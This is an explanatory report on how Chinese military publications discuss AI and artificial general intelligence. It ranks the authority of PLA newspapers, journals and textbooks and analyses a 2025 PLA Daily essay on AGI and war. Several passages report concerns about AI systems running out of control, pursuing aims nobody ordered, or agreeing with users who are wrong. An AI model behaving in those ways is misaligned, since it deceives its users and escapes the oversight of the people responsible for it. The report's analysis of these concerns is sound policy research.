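# What Chinese military publications show about the People's Liberation Army's ideas of artificial general intelligence

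## The Chinese military, its press and its plans for AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes a daily newspaper, academic and technical journals, textbooks and procurement notices. Researchers abroad read these to learn how its officers think about artificial intelligence. Some of that research concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. China's leaders have spoken often about military AI but hardly at all about what AGI would mean for the armed forces, so most of the evidence comes from what officers, engineers and military scholars write for one another.

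### Whom the PLA answers to

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party and serves the Chinese state only through the Party. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. The commission oversees the services, the regional commands that would fight a war, and the military's academies and research institutes. A state commission of the same name has practically the same members. The Ministry of National Defense commands no troops. It mainly deals with foreign militaries and answers journalists' questions.

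Party leaders guard this arrangement closely, since an army loyal to anyone else could remove them. Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, on 30 July 2026 that the Party must keep its "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). (Xinhua is the state news agency.)

The commission once had seven members. In August 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law. That left two active members, one of them Xi (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). In October the Party promoted the other, vice chairman Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo (ABC News, *China elevates military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026; Associated Press,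 *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, 2026). With so few members left, the commission's view of AI in late 2026 is close to Xi's own.

### A newspaper as an instrument of command

The PLA's newspaper is the PLA Daily (Jiefangjun Bao), which first appeared on 1 January 1956. It is the official paper of the CMC and belongs to the commission's Political Work Department, which oversees political education and loyalty in the ranks. Its editors closely follow the line of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper.

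An officer who reads the paper gets the news, but he also learns which policies his superiors expect him to carry out, which phrases he should now use for them, and sometimes who has lost power. Units study its main articles in political education sessions. Promotion depends partly on political reliability, so an officer has good reason to read the paper closely and repeat what he reads.

On 29 October 2026, for example, the Party's Central Committee ended a four-day meeting and approved a communiqué. The PLA's news website carried Xinhua's full text that afternoon as *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026) ("communiqué of the fifth plenary session of the twentieth Central Committee"). Most of it concerns Party discipline. In one passage the Central Committee praised the leadership for removing serious hidden dangers inside the Party, the state and the military. A civilian could read that as a stock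 phrase, but an officer could take it as a warning and as the Party's endorsement of the removal of two senior generals two months earlier.

This double function limits what an outsider can learn from the military press. Its articles about AI show what the leadership wants soldiers to hear, or at least is willing to let them hear, but reveal much less about what any particular officer privately believes. Not every article is an instruction, since a signed essay by a single scholar carries far less weight than an editorial.

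### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

Chinese military writers divide the modernization of their forces into three stages. Mechanization gives a force engines, armour and heavy weapons. To sink an enemy ship, a mechanized navy can send a fast destroyer with powerful guns, but the crew must find the ship themselves. Informatization connects forces through sensors, computers and networks. A radar aircraft can then detect the ship and send its position over a data link to a missile battery on the coast, whose crew never see it. With intelligentization (智能化), the PLA's word for building AI into its forces, software takes over some of the judgement. It distinguishes the warship from fishing boats and tankers in the radar picture, predicts where the ship will go, and proposes which battery should fire.

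The stages overlap in practice. In his July remarks, Xi asked for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for further work on the PLA's network information system. It makes technical sense to pursue both, because an army with poor networks cannot skip straight to AI. Targeting software, for example, is of little use if radar data never reaches it.

Xi wants the PLA to meet a set of goals by 2027, its centenary. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe intelligentization as one of his top priorities and as essential to the PLA's goals. The most ambitious of those goals is to match or overtake the US military by mid-century. The researchers also find that many Chinese military decision-makers have begun to recognise how hard it will be to integrate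 AI. Integration might even create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. In the earlier example of the ship, an enemy could feed false signals to the software that advises the battery when to fire, to try to mislead it.

### How AGI differs from the AI that armies use now

None of this requires AGI. Much military AI does a single task. A program that recognises ships in satellite photographs, for example, cannot plan a brigade's fuel supply. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are less specialised, and a single model can summarise intelligence reports, write software and draft a plan. The usual term for such a system is general-purpose AI, which means that it can be used for many tasks but does not imply that it equals human ability.

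An AGI could do most of the intellectual work of a headquarters staff at least as well as a capable officer, including work nobody had specifically prepared it for. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system has reached that level, and people can disagree about how close a given model comes. A commander who uses ship-recognition software still makes the plan, but an AGI might plan better and faster than he could. He would then have to ask what his approval added, and whether he would notice if the system began to pursue something he had not ordered.

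Terms for advanced AI are ambiguous in both Chinese and English. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI. In English, "superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said that he and Trump had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list of results from the visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI". The PLA's English-language website reprinted that list. An American official's mention of discussing SI with China is therefore not evidence that the two governments discussed AGI.

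### Official statements on military AI

In July, Xi set the direction for the armed forces by calling for the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system" and naming combat capability as the final test of modernization. Sun Zheng, an officer from the CMC's strategic planning office, lectured the Politburo on the subject at the same session. Xinhua's English report of the session does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Varma (2026), writing for Indian readers, put AI in the headline, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, and explained that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools". That explanation is fair, but it is the journalist's own, and it covers much more than a drone programme would need. Xi did not indicate how capable he expected the AI to become.

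The defence ministry had gone further in March 2026, at least in tone. A journalist asked its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War wanted American technology companies to let the military use their AI without restriction, and that US forces had used AI heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry published his reply in Chinese and English under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI should be led by people and kept from running out of control"). Jiang warned against letting AI influence decisions about war too heavily and against giving algorithms power over life and death. He said that these choices erode accountability, risk "technological runaway" and could make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* real, and that people must remain in charge of military AI. The English version adds a more specific commitment,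 absent from the Chinese, that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control.

By the autumn Xi was using similar language with Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that when the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The article does not mention military AI.

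US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major" military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would give a person a part in a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might let a person approve a campaign and leave the individual targets to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

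### Why researchers turn to other military texts

Jiang's warning comes closest to AGI, because losing control of a machine is the fear people most often associate with it. But everything he objected to could happen with much simpler technology. A narrow targeting program can hold the power of life and death if officers stop checking its recommendations. The phrase "human control" is broad enough to fit a rule about drones or one about a machine more intelligent than any human. Jiang was also answering a question about American conduct, which gave him good reason to choose the most alarming comparison he could. These statements do not show whether Chinese planners expect AGI, when they expect it, or what they would do with it.

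Chinese forces have shown off autonomous drones, AI-powered naval weapons and "robot dogs", but experts told Euronews, in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026), that the true extent of the country's military AI remained unclear. Such displays do not show what Chinese officers believe about machines that could plan a war.

In military journals and newspapers, an engineer can explain which part of a system fails and why, and a strategist can speculate about a kind of war that no spokesman would want to discuss at a press conference. This is why Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers.

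What foreign researchers have found in such texts supports three readings:

- General AI would transform war and might escape the control of the people who built it.
- AI is a tool that helps the PLA strike faster and keep its forces supplied.
- AI must stay under the human commander, however capable it becomes.

A single officer could hold all of these views, about different systems or different decades, but they still suggest different priorities. An army that expected AGI to decide the next war would have reason to spend heavily on reaching it first, while one that mainly wanted quicker targeting could spend the same money on sensors and data links and lose little by waiting for AGI.

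Foreign governments can overestimate or underestimate the PLA's pursuit of AGI. If US officials came to believe that the PLA was rushing towards AGI as a war-winning weapon, they would see any pause for safety as giving up the lead. Bessent made a similar argument after Shenzhen, when he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He was talking about cyberattacks, and the argument would be much stronger if officials believed that China was close to a decisive weapon. Chinese planners would then see the United States speeding up and could conclude that it was rushing towards such a weapon itself. This suspicion already exists on the Chinese side. Asked about the United States, Jiang said that China opposed the use of a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance".

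Underestimating Chinese ambition is also dangerous. Analysts who dismissed every mention of AGI as fashion or propaganda might assume that the PLA was only buying better logistics software, even if it was preparing to hand much of its planning to far more capable systems. In that case, its opponents would face those systems in a crisis with no defences against them and no agreement with Beijing on what either side should do if one malfunctioned. The September agreements include a channel for AI incidents and a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but Xinhua's list does not connect the two.

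## Which publications researchers read, and how much authority each carries

Any estimate of what the PLA wants from AI depends on which Chinese texts an analyst has read and whom their authors could speak for. Analysts have long had more trouble judging these texts than finding them. In June 2001, specialists met in Washington for three days to discuss how to study the PLA through the internet and Chinese primary sources. James Mulvenon and Andrew Yang edited their papers as RAND's *A Poverty of Riches* (2003). The title still fits, because officers now publish so much about AI that a foreign reader can find support for almost any view of it.

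According to a University of Southern Denmark page on research into China's military, few studies explain how to evaluate their sources. The page quotes a warning about "deliberately distortive voices" in Chinese publishing that aim to motivate the public or deter rivals rather than to inform.

### PLA Daily

Most researchers start with the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission (CMC). Its readers are mainly serving soldiers and members of the People's Armed Police, and the public has had access to it only since 1987. Lim (2026) points out in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in it without institutional authorisation, though such authorisation is only a minimum standard.

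A news report records an exercise, a visit or a speech, and gives the official wording of a leader's remarks. An editorial or "commentator article" states the newspaper's institutional position, so it has no personal byline. The theory pages carry essays by named officers and scholars, who argue for their own ideas within limits the editors enforce. The best-known theory page is the Military Forum (军事论坛). The PLA's website, China Military Online, also has separate sections for news, comment and theory.

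PLA Daily (2021) ran four essays in its Military Forum, on page 7 of the 21 July 2021 issue. One heading on the page means "contending views" (观点争鸣). The page gives the authors' names but not their ranks or units, so a foreign reader has to find out elsewhere who they are. Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong, writing about drone warfare, expected people to do far less in the combat loop as AI improved. Dong Ming, writing about logistics, wanted a command module with a human in the loop. The three might well agree with one another, since drones and logistics are different problems. But an analyst who quoted only one of these two essays could make the PLA look keen to remove people from the loop, or determined to keep them in it.

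Ideas about AGI are more likely to appear in essays like these than elsewhere in the paper, because an author can speculate there without committing the institution to a position.

Foreign media reports can easily blur the difference between an author's view and the institution's. In June 2026 a PLA Daily article warned that AI models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, and that this could corrupt command decisions. The South China Morning Post reported it under a headline that mentioned China's military and a warning, but didn't make clear whether the military had given the warning or received it.

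### People's Navy

The Chinese navy's official newspaper, People's Navy (Renmin Haijun), has a narrower readership and a more practical purpose. It ran a series of articles to help naval personnel understand intelligentized warfare and Xi's call at the 2022 Party congress to develop unmanned intelligent combat forces faster. In one of them, *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) told readers neither to scorn military AI nor to believe it can do everything. He wrote that AI could change the form of war, but that war would still be bloodshed for political ends.

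The China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI), part of the US Naval War College, translated Zhang's article and another from the same series. The institute describes the second article as much more enthusiastic. Its author expected intelligent unmanned systems to make operations more flexible by removing the need for command and control. Zhang was more cautious, but he still predicted that new kinds of weapon systems would completely change human-centred decision-making. So even in a series officially meant to teach sailors, articles differ on how much to leave to machines.

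A navy newspaper can show what the navy wants its crews to learn and roughly how it explains AI to non-engineers. It is a poor source of ideas about AGI, because its readers need to understand the equipment they will use in the next few years. If the paper never mentioned AGI, that would reveal little about what planners in Beijing discuss.

### China Military Science

The journal China Military Science publishes long papers on high-level military questions, according to the catalogue of Oriprobe, a supplier of Chinese periodicals. The China Military Science Society runs it jointly with the Academy of Military Science, a research institution that reports to the CMC. Its contributors include generals and senior researchers, who write for their peers. Authors have more room to set out an argument and its assumptions than they would in a one-page newspaper essay.

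In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on two articles about AI and command in the latest issue. A Ukrainian version of that report, Sizov's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026) ("Chinese military confirms the leading role of AI in future wars"), gives the articles' main arguments.

Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote the first. He wanted the PLA to gather and analyse huge amounts of combat data so that commanders could see the situation in real time. Algorithms would produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfolded. Zhu expected "cognitive warfare", the contest over what people perceive and decide, to matter more than traditional physical warfare. He also argued that China could gain a large strategic advantage from a fairly small investment in new technologies.

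The second article came from scholars at the same university and at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main science and engineering university. They proposed that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans. This leaves more to the commander than Zhu's automated decisions seem to, though Zhu may have had only routine decisions in mind.

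Both articles, as reported, are about faster and better-informed command, and neither proposal needs AGI. Zhu's rank and the journal's standing make his article more important than an essay by an unknown captain. But he wrote under his own name, and his university specialises in communications technology and the command of ground forces, so he has a professional interest in persuading the PLA to spend more on both. His article is good evidence of what a senior military educator is asking for, but it does not show that the CMC has agreed.

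### The Science of Military Strategy

Foreign analysts give special weight to a series of textbooks called *The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学). Mattis (2015), in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, even treats an analyst's use of it as a test of competence. He contrasts it with *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book much better known abroad, which two colonels wrote as individuals thinking about the future. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science produced the 2013 edition of the textbook and coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments, so its contents are probably acceptable to many parts of the military.

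The RAND report *China's Incomplete Military Transformation*, quoted in Taiwan in Perspective (2015), treats the academy's three editions as "authoritative representations of PLA thinking" on strategy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy* describes the book as an institutional assessment for the rest of the defence establishment and for political leaders. The academy does not use it to announce policy or to assess what Chinese weapons can technically do. Foreign readers had puzzled over whether its statement that China "can" launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack meant that China had the equipment or that it would be allowed to do so. The statement needed no explanation for its intended readers, who already knew the context.

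The 2020 edition needs separate treatment because it comes from a different institution, China's National Defense University (NDU), which trains the PLA's senior commanders. Lists of editions often put it right after the 2013 book, as if both belonged to the same series. But Mattis and the RAND researchers were writing in 2015 about the Academy of Military Science's editions, so their findings do not automatically apply to the NDU's later book. The 2020 book is strong evidence of what the NDU teaches future commanders, but that does not show whether it went through the same coordination as the Academy's editions.

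*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), a short commentary by a doctoral student, reports that intelligentized warfare becomes the dominant form of future conflict in the textbook's 2020 edition. Its discussion of AGI is much weaker. Mayer claims that the PLA sees AGI as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma, but he quotes no passage about AGI from the textbook and cites a 2024 article by Guo Yanan instead. That article may support the claim as an account of Guo's view, but it cannot show what the textbook's authors thought four years earlier.

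Textbooks also go out of date quickly in this field. The 2020 edition came out two years before ChatGPT, so even if it never mentioned AGI, that would be weak evidence about what the NDU teaches in 2026.

### Technical journals

Engineers at NUDT and other military institutions publish in journals such as *Command Control & Simulation* and *National Defense Technology*. Other specialists review the papers, and authors who work for the military need security clearance to publish. The intended readers are engineers and researchers who want to know how a method works. Yuan (2026) cites several examples in *China and AI-Military Integration*, including a March 2026 paper by Li Teng and colleagues on how AI could improve each step of the "OODA loop", in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. Another, by Han Hongtao in 2022, examines possible uses of AI in nuclear combat systems.

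These journals are often franker than newspapers. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to learn what Chinese defence experts saw as obstacles to military AI. Engineers have a professional reason to describe such obstacles, since a paper that solves a problem must first explain it. They may also describe some obstacles to argue for research money.

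Technical papers are a much weaker guide to what soldiers use. In April 2026, CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* reported that the PLA had an AI agent in service for battalion command that made decisions 43 percent faster than human commanders. The report relied on a paper in *Command Control & Simulation* by the system's developers, who have links to the PLA and NUDT. A reviewer can check whether a method is sound and a comparison fair, but normally cannot confirm which battalions have the software.

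The journals are most useful for studying ideas about AGI when an author explains what present systems cannot do and what it would take to fix that. They reveal less about strategy, because an engineer who improves a planning program may have no opinion on whether machines will one day replace generals. Purchase notices also reveal more about technical needs than about strategy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these notices for signs of what the PLA wants to buy.

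### Study Times and official social media

Study Times (学习时报) is the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Party officials. Military scholars write there to reach civilian officials, including some who may influence research budgets and industrial policy. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*, an English digest, describes a Study Times article in which an expert urged China to seize the opportunity that military AI offers and "overtake on the bend". The expert also wanted road maps, more talent and closer cooperation with civilian companies. Such an article can show how advocates of military AI present their case to the Party, but it carries no authority as a statement of PLA doctrine.

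The English digest also attributes some of the expert's arguments to "Study Times" itself, which makes one person's recommendations look like the view of a Party institution.

Junzhengping (钧正平) is a commentary account on Chinese social media aimed at the general public. The name looks like a person's but sounds like "military and political commentary", and staff of the PLA's media organisation write under it. They post short, combative pieces, often about the United States or Taiwan. Because the account is official, a post can show which message military propagandists want people to repeat. But they choose their words to persuade and attract attention, so a post about uncontrollable American AI would be better evidence about propaganda than about Chinese planning.

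### How analysts rank authority

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) gives the most systematic ranking of official statements, as part of a study of how foreign governments could tell when Beijing was preparing to use force. It ranks statements first by speaker. A statement by the Party's general secretary outranks one by another Politburo member, which outranks one by a provincial leader. Within the military, the CMC and its chairman come first, followed by the heads of the central departments and then regional commanders. Ministries have their own ranking, with a spokesman's answers to journalists near the bottom.

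By this measure, Xi's words to Trump in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control carry the highest authority, and Jiang Bin's comparison with *The Terminator* carries much less. Godwin and Miller also advise caution when only foreign media report a leader's words, because Beijing has not checked the wording. That caution applies to Bessent's account of what Xi agreed to.

Godwin and Miller's ranking of newspapers begins with the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Its editorials (社论) carry more authority than its commentator articles (本报评论员文章). The authority of articles by an "observer" or "special commentator" is less certain, and they call these "quasi-authoritative". Editorials and commentator articles in the PLA Daily represent that newspaper, but they rank at least one level below those in the People's Daily. Signed articles do not represent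 the regime.

Interpreting bylines takes practice. The opinion menu of People's Daily Online has eighteen headings, including editorials, commentator articles and several pen names that look like ordinary personal names. Godwin and Miller warn that such labels come into and fall out of use, so an analyst has to know what each one meant when an article was published.

An article does not gain authority when a more senior outlet reprints it. On 17 November 2026, People's Daily Online carried an article on how intelligent technologies could help the military put its theories to use, crediting the PLA Daily as the source. The article came from the theory pages of that military newspaper, but someone who found it on People's Daily Online could easily take it for the view of the Party's main newspaper.

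Godwin and Miller then looked at set phrases. Before China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, the wording in the People's Daily grew steadily more threatening. An editorial of 10 November 1978 told Hanoi not to "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings". By 25 December the paper was telling the Vietnamese not to complain later that they had not been clearly warned. China had used similar phrases before earlier wars, including its 1962 war with India, so analysts could learn what the phrases meant.

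For AGI, researchers have no earlier episode in which they can check which phrase about advanced AI came before which decision. They can still use set phrases to tell whether an author is repeating official language or departing from it, but an unusual phrase might be a signal, a personal habit or an editor's oversight.

The ranking is also limited as a guide to ideas. Godwin and Miller needed to know how firmly a statement committed the Chinese leadership. An editorial is excellent evidence of that, but its writers rarely explore questions the leadership has not settled. A signed essay commits only its author but may contain much more thought. Other researchers therefore also ask who the author is and whether officials are likely to use the work. *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications* (Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy, 2021) presents a method for judging how relevant Chinese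 scholars' publications are to policy.

Studies use "authoritative" in different senses. Godwin and Miller use it for a text that expresses the leadership's position, while the RAND researchers used it for a textbook that represents the PLA's strategic thinking. CMSI calls People's Navy authoritative, although individual authors write much of the newspaper. These uses are all reasonable, but a reader who confuses them could mistake Zhang's advice to sailors for an order from Xi.

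Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for certain themes. This is a good way to find out how often an idea recurs in the newspaper, but a simple count gives an editorial the same weight as an essay by an unknown officer.

### Placing a signed article on AGI

On 21 January 2025 the PLA Daily printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on how AGI might change war. Both belong to the NDU's College of Joint Operations. An English translation appeared on the internet forum LessWrong in 2026, with notes on the source and the authors that are detailed enough to judge roughly how much authority the essay has.

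The essay appeared in the CMC's own newspaper, which ranks high as a publisher, but it carries much less authority because it is a signed piece on page 7, in the Military Forum. Godwin and Miller would not count it as a statement by the PLA. It was also part of a regular column on intelligentized warfare, which had already run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. The editors had space to fill, so the essay's publication was not significant in itself.

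A slogan from Xi, "Study military affairs, study war, study fighting", appeared above the essay. It is a standing banner that also appears on the Military Forum page of July 2021, so it does not show that Xi personally endorsed the essay. Xinhua's website and other Chinese sites reposted the essay, which brought it more readers but did not add to its authority.

Hu's career, however, adds to his authority. He has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of his military awards, though that was in honour of Hu's service and is not an endorsement of everything he later wrote. By 2020 his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform, so commanders are more likely to have heard of his ideas than those of most contributors to the page. His expertise is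 also relevant, because people who build wargames have to think about how a machine could represent a commander's decisions.

The wording suggests an open discussion. Rong and Hu phrase many of their main points as questions, and an editor's afterword ends by asking where AGI and intelligentized warfare are heading. Leaders who wanted officers to follow a settled line on AGI would be unlikely to present the subject this way.

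The essay is best read as having much less authority than an editorial and somewhat more than an ordinary signed piece. It shows that by early 2025 a prominent military educator was thinking seriously about AGI, and that the CMC's newspaper was willing to publish such thinking for its readers. The translator goes further, arguing that it seems wrong to assume that China's top leaders are not thinking strategically about AGI. The translator may be right, but the essay alone doesn't show what CMC members had read or discussed.

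### What foreign readers can obtain

The PLA restricts some journals and teaching materials to its own personnel, and foreigners can seldom get them legally. Even important public books can be hard to find. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* was hard to find abroad until Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, obtained a Chinese copy and put it online.

Journal databases often show foreign users only an article's abstract, which usually gives the conclusion without the conditions attached to it. Those conditions matter a great deal in an article about handing decisions to machines. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, also suspended many foreign subscribers' access to some collections, including dissertations and conference papers. References can be incomplete too. Mayer's reference for Guo's article gives the database but not the journal, so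 a reader cannot tell from it how much authority the article has.

Web pages also disappear. The translator of Rong and Hu's essay once opened a PDF of the full newspaper issue in which it appeared, but the link later stopped working. The essay's text is still online, but the PDF also showed where the editors had placed it and what they had printed around it, which helps show how much authority it carries.

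Many people who write about the PLA in English cannot read Chinese, so they depend on others to choose and translate texts. CMSI translates articles from *People's Navy*. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, has published an English version of the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025), a monthly newsletter, summarises recent Chinese military writing on strategy and technology. Its April 2026 issue, *PLA Watch #18*, noted a rise in PLA commentary on American use of AI in war.

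These services save researchers a great deal of time, but they also decide what most foreigners will see. CMSI's director introduced Zhang's article by explaining that the institute often receives questions about AI in the Chinese navy. That is a sensible reason to translate it, but it makes the translated articles an unrepresentative sample of the newspaper. Someone who read only them would think Chinese sailors read about AI more often than they do.

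Each retelling can also introduce errors. In the Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, Zhu hopes for breakthroughs in "supersonic" weapons. Armed forces have had those for decades, so he almost certainly wrote about hypersonic weapons, which are much faster. A specialist will notice that mistake but might miss a similar one about how much control a commander keeps over a machine.

Summaries can also blur the differences between sources. Yuan draws on PLA newspapers, technical journals and civilian magazines, but often attributes their claims simply to "Chinese analysts". Readers can usually tell the sources apart by checking the footnotes, although one footnote contains only the words "Chinese sources here", apparently a placeholder that was never replaced. Mattis advises researchers to explain which sources they chose and why, so that others can check their judgement.

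Delay is harder to avoid. Wang and colleagues' RAND study, published in March 2026, describes the PLA's direction as of mid-2025. Rong and Hu's essay took even longer to reach English readers. *PLA Watch* mentioned it briefly in March 2025, and a specialist blog published a partial translation, with errors, in January 2026. The fuller version on LessWrong, which its translator produced with AI and then edited, came later still. For more than a year, most foreigners debating whether the PLA was thinking about AGI had not read this essay, one of the few in which PLA scholars addressed AGI directly.

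## The view that general AI would transform war and might escape control

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, but other Chinese officers had predicted for years that AI would make war fundamentally different.

### Earlier predictions of a break

In 2017 the American researcher Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* that some PLA thinkers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow and commanders have to leave many decisions to machines. An officer who predicted this was not necessarily predicting AGI, because machines could be fast enough without being generally intelligent. A ship's missile-defence program, for example, may react before any sailor can but be useless for everything else.

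In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, drew largely on PLA Daily articles to examine how large a change PLA authors expected from AI. Some predicted a complete break with earlier warfare. Li Shijiang and colleagues, from the same NDU college as Rong and Hu, compared AI with gunpowder and the steam engine. Others saw it as the next step in informatization. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering combined these views, classing AI as a kind of information technology but one he thought could change war as much as nuclear weapons had if it advanced far enough. Iida judged that most participants in the debate could roughly agree on this position, which made the revolution conditional on technology that nobody yet had.

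Li Minghai of the NDU went further in the PLA Daily in January 2019, writing that with better neural networks, AI might deepen its self-awareness and make strategic decisions with no human involved. According to Iida's summary, Li counted this among the ways AI would improve decisions in war. Six years later, Rong and Hu were much less comfortable with the idea.

### The essay and its translation

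*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* filled a page of the PLA Daily's Military Forum on 21 January 2025. Hu, the wargame designer, has written more than ten books and won several national science awards. The translator reports nothing about Rong except the college where both work, so the essay's standing depends mostly on Hu's reputation.

The English version's footnotes give the Chinese for about fifteen expressions, and most of the translations are sound. Two affect the argument, one about whether AGI could ever master the practice of war and the other about surprise attack.

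The essay has five parts, each headed by a question. An editor's note at the top defines AGI as human-level intelligence, though the authors do not always use the term that way.

### Whether AGI merely enables existing weapons

Rong and Hu reject the opinion, which they say many people hold, that large AI models can only improve the weapons an army already has. On this view, AI resembles cyberweapons, which raised high hopes in many countries but now look somewhat overrated. The Chinese word for a technology that improves existing ones is 赋能 ("enabling"), a term used often in Chinese economic policy.

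Rong and Hu reply that AGI is different because it would react faster than people, know far more, and give autonomous weapons the speed and numbers to overwhelm a defence. They put most weight on their claim that AGI would accelerate science and technology. A better radar improves an air-defence battery once, but a machine that does the work of a research institute could improve the radar, the missile and its own successor, so a small lead in AGI might grow into a large lead in everything else.

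This is a good reason to treat AGI as more than an enabling technology, but the paper gives it only one sentence and doesn't explain how quickly a new design would become a weapon that factories can build and soldiers can use. The paper also weakens its case by adding that "enabling" is too modest a word for current military AI, including logistics and training software. If that is true of today's logistics software, it doesn't distinguish AGI.

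Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AGI would probably give military advantages to the country that developed it, but does not try to judge how soon that might happen. Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, raised the opposite possibility in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, six days after the essay appeared.

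The PLA Daily has continued to print both opinions. In October 2026 an article on the direction of military intelligentization opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical progress forces changes in fighting, often against the commander's will. Earlier that month "Military rules come before algorithms" (军规先于算法) argued instead that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organisation, tactics and command. The title of PLA Daily's November article *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("a brief analysis of how AI enables") includes the word that Rong and Hu had resisted.

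### Whether AGI would end war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. Some scholars infer from this that if AGI made those judgements more accurate, there should be fewer wars, and perhaps none.

Rong and Hu accept that AGI could prevent many miscalculations, but they argue that war would survive for several reasons. Some wars have causes other than miscalculation. AGI is also opaque and unpredictable, and nobody has experience of using it, so it would create a new "artificial intelligence fog" while clearing some of the existing fog of war. Finally, a leader with an excellent forecasting machine might become overconfident and gamble. The last point is a good one, because people tend to stop checking forecasts that are usually right.

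They then argue that AGI could make war more likely, in steps that are easy to miss in the compressed original:

1. AGI gives weapons such speed and numbers that attack becomes stronger than defence.
2. A country that waits for an attack will therefore suffer badly.
3. Even a country that wants only to be safe does best by striking first.
4. Its rival can reason in the same way, so each has more cause to fear the other.

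Political scientists call this a security dilemma, a situation in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others less safe.

The third step does not follow from the second, because being able to attack strongly doesn't necessarily make it better to attack first. Suppose a government values peace at 0, being struck first at −100 and striking first at −40, since even a successful war brings losses. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p*, waiting is worth −100*p* on average, so striking first is better whenever *p* is above 0.4. But if enough of the enemy's forces would survive to hit back hard, striking first might be worth −90, and the government should wait unless *p* is above 0.9.

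Defences against nuclear missiles, for example, are poor, yet a first strike is unattractive against a country whose submarines can retaliate. For the argument to work, AGI would have to find and destroy most of an opponent's retaliatory forces, and Rong and Hu give no reason to think it could.

They also do not explain why AGI would help attackers more than defenders. In a 2019 article that Iida describes, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science named air, missile and network defence as tasks for which AI should have command authority. These are the tasks in which human reactions fall furthest short of the speed needed.

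Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian scholars in Beijing, raise a further objection in their article on AI and the form of war. They argue that AI encourages decentralised networks of forces, which are more flexible and more likely to survive, and so to be able to retaliate. They conclude that AI strengthens conventional deterrence between great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact. However, they were writing about the AI of 2020, which they describe as a tool for processing data by explicit rules, so their conclusion may not extend to AGI.

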